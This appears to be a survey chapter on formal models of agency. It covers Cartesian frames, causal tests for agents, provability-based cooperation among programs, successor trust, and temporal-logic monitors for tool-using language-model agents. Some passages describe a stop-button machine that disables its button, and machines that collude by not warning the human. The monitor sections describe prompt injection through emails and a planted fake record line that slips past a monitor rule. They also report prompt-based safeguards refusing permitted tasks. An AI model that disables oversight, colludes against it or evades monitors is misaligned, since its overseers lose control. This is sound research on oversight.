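The last two columns are identical. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) treat frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. They call moving part of an agent into the environment "externalizing" and the reverse "internalizing". If we internalize the filter and merge duplicate rows, we get back the original table for the machine. The whole machine can ensure {dead, off}, but neither the planner nor the filter can do so alone. Coalition logic could also express this if its list of agents included the planner and the filter from the start. The theory of frames adds a way to get from one list of agents to another.

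The level of detail can change as well. If we record only whether the machine is running, live and dead become the same world. The machine's two rows are then identical, so it has only one option.

A morphism compares two frames, C and D. It translates each option a of C's agent into an option g(a) of D's agent, and each option f of D's environment into an option k(f) of C's environment, so that

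a · k(f) = g(a) · f

The left side is an entry in C's table and the right side an entry in D's. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* proves that if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. For example, the machine could have a third option, shutting itself down, which leads to off in both columns. There is then a morphism from the old frame to the new one that maps each old option to itself. There is none in the other direction, because no row of the old table has off in both columns. The new machine can ensure {off} but no longer observes it, because the "wait" column now contains off as well as live and dead.

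Cartesian frames have no counterpart to Pauly's axioms, which let us derive claims about ability without looking at a table. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009) notes that Chu spaces, which are the same mathematical objects as Cartesian frames, form models of linear logic. But a formula of linear logic in these models stands for a whole frame, whereas a formula of coalition logic is a claim about what somebody can do. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave probability for later work.

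Time is not built in either, but Garrabrant hopes to derive it from the tables. Agents cannot control what they observe, which suggests that observations come before their choices. The stop button is a reason for caution, because the machine "observes" a press that happens at the same moment as its choice.

Cartesian frames resolve the complaint that theories of agency fix the boundary permanently. They help less with the rest of the objection, because within any one frame the agent is still separate from its environment and free to choose any row. Two machines that run identical software therefore cause the same problem as in standard stit logic. We can again treat them as one agent, but the theory has no rule for when to do so.

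### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. This test excludes a rock, even though we can write a table whose rows are the rock's possible sizes. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit passes the test because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

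The main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. Going right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

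To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a "mechanism", a second variable that specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. Further experiments separate means from ends. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, but would stop if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position is only a means to its goal, the cheese.

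The same experiments would work on a stop-button machine that usually cuts. Engineers could rewire it so that working disables the button and cutting does not, then let the machine learn about the change. If it switches to working, it is choosing its action for the effect on the button. The engineers could then also make the task continue whether or not the button is disabled. If the machine no longer responds to the rewiring, it was disabling the button only to continue the task.

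The agent may include the process that designed it. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed after training. This is awkward for an operator, because the fixed policy is what cuts the button. Some fixed networks do adapt to what they read, though. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that language models can learn from their prompts, and treat adaptation as a matter of degree.

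Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally, and another is that the experimenter can set each mechanism to any deterministic function. The procedure can fail when an assumption does not hold. If a human and a robot share a single goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, even though the human might still need to switch the robot off.

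*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the approach to groups. It proves that a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if the mechanisms of its parts are independent of each other and the description of the group preserves all differences in what the group responds to.

### Does the answer depend on the description?

Someone still has to choose the variables for the causal test. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out an agent's real goal, the procedure labels the direct causes of that goal as goals instead. If the machine's only goal is to finish its task, but the model has no variable for the task, a disabled button will look like a goal in itself.

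Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. For example, the boundary of a person with a stick may or may not include the stick, and a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20. They conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, and call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

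"Arbitrary" seems too strong a word for the causal test. Once we have chosen the variables, experiments determine whether the policy adapts, and we can add the missing task variable and repeat them. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might prefer frames that predict or explain more, but we still make that choice before the test. The experimenter also chooses the boundary in more recent work, such as *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which measures how an agent and its environment disturb each other.

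### Agents smaller than their world

Neither approach explains how an agent should reason about a world too large for it to represent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the agent as an automaton inside its environment, so the number of its internal states limits what it can remember and compute.

Other researchers start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI is therefore not one that the first AIXI considers, so guarantees that assume the agent considers its actual environment do not apply.

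Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, the agent can fail to learn even an environment that repeats its last action. After a standard correction to its probabilities, the agent learns every deterministic computable environment. It is an open question whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose such actions itself.

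Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about a version that uses a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. This agent can consider environments that contain agents like itself, but it still has unlimited computing power. In the most radical proposal they discuss, the agent is only a collection of bits in the computation that runs its universe. They think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

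## Agents that reason about each other's programs

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device, but an ordinary program can also predict another program by proving theorems about its code, even when each is trying to predict the other. The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

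| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 0 each where two cooperators would get 2.

Now suppose each player submits a program, which reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe an old example they call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's CliqueBot would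 then defect too. But CliqueBot also defects against a CliqueBot with one variable renamed. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that run each other never finish.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with programs that search for proofs. In this section, □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself proves. Provability logic, or GL (after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb), has these principles:

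- If φ is provable, so is □φ.
- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- □φ → □□φ
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ

The logic of knowledge has counterparts of all but the last. It also has K_iφ → φ, whereas GL lacks □φ → φ. If PA proves only truths, every instance of □φ → φ is true, but PA cannot prove them all. By Löb's theorem of 1955, PA proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Gödel's methods let us construct such a sentence for any φ. Each of the following lines is provable in PA.

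1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). We constructed ψ this way.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). If ψ is provable, so is □ψ → φ, and □ distributes over the arrow.
4. □ψ → □φ. This follows from 3, because □ψ → □□ψ.
5. □ψ → φ. This follows from 4 and 1.
6. ψ. By 2, line 5 is equivalent to ψ.
7. □ψ. We have just proved ψ.
8. φ. This follows from 5 and 7.

If φ is a contradiction, ⊥, then □φ → φ means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it proved ⊥, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and PrudentBot, described below, has to work around it.

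### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit FairBot.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent with the definition. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates". PA proves:

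1. □A → B and □B → A. This is the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The same argument does not show that both defect. If PA is consistent and proves that FairBot 1 defects, then FairBot 2 will find no proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, and will defect too. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the counterpart of line 4 for defection.

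The proof uses only what the programs search for, so the FairBots may be written in different programming languages. They may even use incompatible axioms. A FairBot that assumes PA is consistent cooperates with one that assumes PA is inconsistent, because both systems contain everything the proof uses.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could have got 3. PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if

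- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the check about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot passes, because it would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and a consistent PA does not prove this falsehood. PA+1 can therefore prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot. Since FairBot passes this check, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate exactly if PA proves that the other does, and the proof for two FairBots applies again. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, but would not if it used PA for both checks.

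The check against a third program is essential. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program. The program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a facetious example. Someone with a cold wonders whether to go out and infect others. The virus might be said to have "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to spread it in return. The example supports defecting against things that cannot respond to us, but it is less convincing for an opponent with interests of its own. Barasz and colleagues partly concede this, saying that if we cared enough about the virus, the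 payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Working out a match

Nobody has to search for proofs to find out what these programs do. Barasz and colleagues call them modal agents, because a formula of provability logic describes each one, with every mention of the opponent's actions inside a □. We can evaluate such formulas on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every world with a lower number. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every □φ is true there, even □⊥. (PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so the chain has to include such a world.)

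When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the check that CooperateBot cooperates succeeds in every world. The other check is □(¬□⊥ → "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot"). The quoted statement is false in every world, so this check reduces to □□⊥.

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot's action | C | C | D | D |

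As we move up the chain, a statement of the form □φ can change only from true to false, because each step adds a world where φ has to be true. Once two neighbouring worlds agree on all the □ statements involved, nothing changes further up. Worlds 2 and 3 agree, so the calculation stops, and PrudentBot defects. Worlds 0 and 1 agree on the action but not on □⊥, so stopping there would have given the wrong answer.

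Two FairBots both cooperate in world 0. In each higher world, they cooperate because both cooperated in all lower worlds. Löb's theorem is therefore a form of induction on the chain: if a statement is true in each world whenever it is true in all lower worlds, it is true in every world.

### No program is best against everyone

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they cannot single out a program by its code. But Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which do not.

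Whether an agent is safe from exploitation also depends on its possible opponents. JustBot cooperates with X if X provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program can exploit it by checking for FairBot's exact code, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else.

Another family of programs, WaitFairBot, uses successively stronger assumptions about consistency. Barasz and colleagues state, giving only a proof sketch, that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot achieve mutual cooperation with any sufficiently late member of this family. They leave open whether a weaker but still useful notion of optimality exists. In another game, matching pennies, there is no equilibrium between modal agents even if players choose their agents at random, according to *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*.

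### Limited time

FairBot searches for a proof with no time limit, but a real program has to stop at some point. FairBot(k) is a version that checks only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. One might expect two copies of it to defect against each other, since each has to prove, in at most k symbols, that the other's search succeeds.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that bounded agents can cooperate. The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and φ(k) is a statement about the number k. In a later formulation, the theorem is that if the system proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some threshold, then φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for all sufficiently large k. Mutual cooperation follows when φ(k) is "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself".

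The theorem requires an efficient proof system that can express every computable function and write the number k in about log k symbols. Critch also assumed that the system can abbreviate formulas and can verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. The last condition concerns the step from □ψ to □□ψ in Löb's proof, which requires additional symbols here, whereas GL does not count proof length.

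*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the theorem for a specific system based on PA that has no abbreviations. It uses a weaker bound on verification, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs much shorter than k. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of the formalization, and the proof checker Lean verified every theorem.

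They also settled an open question about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping C and D throughout exchanges FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k), and turns every proof about them into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two must therefore take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots both defect, even though, unlike FairBot, they cooperate by default.

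PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of a false statement fails, and this may take a longer proof than any that FairBot's search covered. Duclaux and colleagues show that if all the searches have the same limit, whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself depends on an open problem about how long a proof of limited consistency has to be. A larger limit for the check against DefectBot seems the natural repair, since PA can verify that any particular failed search fails if the proof can use enough symbols.

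The programs are still impractical. The theorem guarantees cooperation above some unspecified value of k, and searching all proofs of that length would take far too long.

A different rule at least shortens the reasoning. Let E mean that everyone in a group cooperates, and let each member cooperate if it can prove □E → E. Then □(□E → E) → E is true by design. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor to derive E:

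1. E → (□E → E). This is a tautology.
2. □E → □(□E → E). This follows from 1.
3. □E → E. This follows from 2 and the members' rule.
4. □(□E → E). Line 3 is provable.
5. E. This follows from 4 and the members' rule.

The proof needs no self-referential ψ or step from □E to □□E. It takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for a proof that first derives Löb's theorem. A bounded version was still in progress when the post appeared.

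### Partial information and language models

Agents usually know something about each other but cannot read each other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over its possible opponents. If players can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game, and both players defect.

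In their experiments with eight programs, a program cooperated if it assigned at least a required probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. When this probability was 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, all equilibria were mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures assume that the unresolved proofs do not fit within the limit. If they do fit, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

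Cooperation in this sense may be bad for everyone else. Suppose two machines with stop buttons are each meant to warn the human if the other is about to disable its button. If each has an incentive to report the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and "cooperating" means that nobody warns the human. Transparency between the machines could then make oversight worse.

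Instead of searching for a proof, an agent can have a language model read its opponent's code and judge what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names hidden and comments removed, and 84% of the time with every name replaced by a meaningless string. These scores are high, but FairBot is safe only if it never mistakes a defector for a cooperator. The models also had an easier question than FairBot, which must predict how the opponent will respond to FairBot itself.

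Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games, with access to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and relied more on past moves than on reading code. The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate evolution among agents instructed to cooperate honestly, deceive where useful, or maximize their payoff. Populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the payoff maximizers took over.

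In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to improve two agents' programs in turn. The model read one agent's code, wrote a program for the other in response, and revised it using error messages and scores. In three small coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome. In a task where two agents had to collect food together, some runs came close to the best known score, but the average score was unstable and fell in later steps. The small games gave both players the same payoff, and the food task was fully cooperative, so the agents never faced the incentive to defect that makes the prisoner's dilemma difficult.

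### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it causes trouble for an agent that wants to hand over to a successor. Suppose the stop-button machine takes an action only if PA proves the action safe, meaning that it will not leave the button dead. An engineer offers to replace the machine with a faster one that follows the same rule. Before agreeing, the machine would like to reason as follows:

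1. The successor will take action a only if □safe(a).
2. If □safe(a), then safe(a).
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The machine can verify line 1 by reading the successor's code. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves line 2 only for actions that it already proves safe. The machine would have to find a safety proof for each action the successor might take, so it would gain little from the successor's speed. The same obstacle arises if the machine evaluates whether to trust its own future decisions. *Embedded Agency* calls this the tiling agents problem, following 2013 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, and describes a harder version in which the successor is also more intelligent.

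Adding line 2 as an axiom for every action would let the machine trust a successor that uses PA, but not one that uses the resulting stronger system. If each agent can trust only a weaker successor, reasoning power declines with every replacement. A system that contained □φ → φ for its *own* proofs would be inconsistent, since Löb's theorem would let it prove every φ.

The usual logics of knowledge and belief have the same weakness if their language allows self-referential sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that S5, for example, which contains K_iφ → φ, becomes inconsistent when such sentences are allowed, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction. The formulas about the human and the machine in earlier sections are safe because none of them can refer to itself.

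One partial remedy is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests this, and adds that a self-modifying machine could achieve something similar by restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the successor hands over its proofs, the old machine can check them, which is usually much easier than finding them. The old machine then has a proof of safe(a) and does not need line 2. This would not help if the successor had to act faster than the old machine could check.

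*Paradoxes of rational agency* also describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. However, neither construction allows an agent to trust everything its own system proves.

Another possibility is to require less than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a hypothetical estimation method that revises its estimates in response to new arguments. Evidence that a good argument exists could change an estimate before anyone finds the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule out this kind of self-trust, but nobody has yet specified such a method precisely enough to be sure.

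*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) instead limits what the agent has to verify. It studies agents that check each proposed change to themselves before adopting it, and finds that self-reference causes a gap that better measures of success cannot close. The gap closes only when evaluation is bounded and proposals are finite. For the stop-button machine, this could mean approving a successor for a fixed number of steps and checking again before extending the approval.

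## Checking agents built on language models

The programs in the previous section prove theorems about each other's source code. A language model's developer can likewise read its weights, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove that the model will do only what its users want. Listing the regions where the networks in the highway study went wrong took hours, even though their input was only a few positions and speeds. A language model's input can be any text, including an email that an attacker has written. An agent built on one also deals with customers, websites and other companies' software, for which nobody has a transition table. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for such an agent's whole plan.

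Checking the agent's actions is much easier. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) that the model's reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to do something such as look up an order or send money. Each call has a name and arguments in a fixed format, so a runtime monitor can check it against a formula before the software carries it out. The highway monitors took their formulas from a proof about moving cars, but the formulas for a customer-service agent usually come from a company's written policy, and no theorem shows that obeying the policy is enough to prevent harm.

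### No payment without approval

Suppose the policy is that an agent may not make a payment without earlier approval. To express this, we can add an operator for the past, where Once φ is true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. The rule is then

G(pay → Once approve)

With future operators and the "until" of ATL, the same rule is (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay, meaning no payment until an approval, or no payment ever. A monitor for this rule needs to store only whether an approval has occurred.

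The rule ignores what the approval was for. A stricter version mentions the invoice:

G ∀x (pay(x) → Once approve(x))

The monitor now has to store a list of approved invoices. Here is what the two monitors do with five proposed calls.

| Step | Proposed call | First rule | Rule with invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(17) | allow | allow |
| 2 | pay(17) | block | block |
| 3 | approve(17) | allow | allow |
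| 4 | pay(17) | allow | allow |
| 5 | pay(18) | allow | block |

At step 5, the first rule lets the approval of invoice 17 cover invoice 18. Both rules also allow the agent to pay invoice 17 twice, and preventing that would require another rule that counts payments.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempts from completed effects. If the trace includes the payment blocked at step 2, both formulas are false from then on, and a monitor that blocks calls whenever its formula is false will also refuse the legitimate payment at step 4. The table therefore assumes the trace contains only calls that went through, although a separate log should record the attempt.

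Ferrando proves that blocking keeps the trace of completed effects safe if every effect passes through the monitor, the monitor checks effects one at a time and rejects every unsafe one, and rejected calls do not run. The guarantee does not cover a payment that the agent makes through a program that isn't connected to the monitor.

### Safety and liveness

The payment rule is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite step of the trace, and no later step can repair it. No finite trace can violate a liveness property, because some continuation would always satisfy it. An example is G(refund → F confirm), the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every refund. Even if the agent has made a thousand calls since a refund without confirming it, the next call could still be the confirmation.

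A monitor can block the first violation of a safety property, but it can't do the same for a liveness property, because no single step violates one. The usual remedy is to add a deadline, which makes the requirement a safety property. For example, "confirm the refund within three calls" is a safety property because three calls without a confirmation violate it.

Another remedy is to judge the rule when the agent's session ends. In Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, the refund rule stays pending until then. The monitor then reminds the agent of anything outstanding, and counts the rule as broken if the agent does nothing about it.

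Knowledge of the environment can also let a monitor detect violations that it couldn't detect from the observed modes alone. The stop-button requirement G(harmful → F off) is a liveness property, so no finite sequence of modes violates it by itself. But a monitor that has the transition table can report a violation as soon as the button stops working on a machine with a harmful task, because the table allows no continuation in which the machine turns off.

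### Blocking calls while the agent works

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a monitor that checks each call as the language model produces it:

1. The model proposes a call, for example to look up an order.
2. Agent-C fetches any facts the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.
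4. If so, the call runs. If not, the model has to propose something else, and after repeated failures it receives an error message.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline, in which a second language model plays the customer. The shop's agent must, for example, identify customers before opening their orders, and may send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The comparison includes DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy in English, and AgentSpec, which applies rules when particular events occur. In the table, "done" means the agent completed the task and obeyed the policy.

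| Agent | Shop: obeyed | Shop: done | Airline: obeyed | Airline: done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

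For each business, they also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop tasks on its own and in none with Agent-C.

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules. It guarantees compliance with the policy only if the rules translate the policy correctly. The "done" columns count a task as a failure if the agent completed it by breaking a rule. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 76.5% of the shop tasks while obeying the policy, and broke the policy in another 7.0%. If it finished all of those too, it completed 83.5% of the tasks, more than the 80.5% it completed with Agent-C. The table therefore doesn't show whether the monitor reduced the number of completed tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor increased the average time for an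 ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

ContrAgent uses contracts that pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent makes refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. ContrAgent also tests whether all the contracts in a library can be satisfied at once, which can reveal conflicting rules before an agent encounters them.

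Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, where agents have to follow operating procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks per domain with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
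| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

An agent with the procedure in its prompt often refuses permitted tasks too, especially when there are many rules. For procedures with ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while with ContrAgent it completed all of them. With a weaker model, the agent with the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its verdict doesn't depend on the model. SOPBench is a favourable test, though, because it supplies each procedure as an explicit structure of constraints, so nobody had to interpret an ambiguous policy.

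Both results look better than an earlier one that Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax". In that study, which also used τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the goal. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding rests on a single study. The difference may arise because Agent-C blocks every unsafe route its rules cover, so an agent will eventually either find a permitted route or give up.

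### What monitors miss

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks instead of running agents themselves. They checked the runs with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal formulas that can quantify over data. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. In STAC, an attack is a chain of tool calls that each look harmless. The five rules had the same form as the payment rule. They required earlier approval for destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

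The rules fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%) and at the harmful last step of 347 of 483 STAC chains (71.8%). They also fired in 36 of 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack (29.3%). A monitor that fires this often on legitimate tasks may be useful for flagging runs for human review, but few companies would let it block calls.

The temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run. "Payment without earlier approval" therefore means the same as "payment" there, and a list of risky keywords would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, because both the attacker and the customer want to move money. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent,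 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain a permission before the agent changes anything.

A rule that uses more of the history does better. Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no payment without approval" with "no payment to a payee who has not appeared in the account's records". In the banking runs, false alarms from the rule fell from 44% to 24%, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The new rule allows a payment to a regular supplier but still flags one to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

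Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs with a rule against sending anything to a target that came from a tool's output, unless it was one of the task's legitimate targets. On GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 47.7% to 11.1%. The agent would still have completed 71.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 72.6% without the monitor. This small drop depends on having a list of the legitimate targets, which the researchers took partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A monitor in an office would have no such list for a new task.

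Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed across 22 models, 82% involved no harmful call. These included attacks that only distract the agent or put something false into its answer to the user. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

How much a monitor misses also depends on how closely its rules fit the test. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues detected 23.6% of the unsafe records with general rules. They attribute the low figure to harms that depend on the meaning of a text, such as bad advice. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe records with rules written from R-Judge's own list of risks.

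Neither replay can show what a live agent would have done after being blocked. The agent might have asked the user for permission, or looked for another way to do the same harm, as in the study of the verifier tax.

### Wrong labels and wrong formulas

A monitor evaluates formulas on labelled events, so somebody has to decide which tool calls count as "pay" or "approve". Kekatos and colleagues labelled calls using keywords in tool names. At first the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging program Slack, so the monitor treated them as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The keywords gave exactly the right label for 87% of 54 hand-labelled tool names. With other reasonable labellings, detection in AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

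An attacker can also exploit the labels. The payee rule accepts anyone who has appeared in the account's records. Kekatos and colleagues added one line, formatted like an account record, to the text the agent had read, and 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged no longer triggered it. They then changed the rule to accept only names returned by a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the rule.

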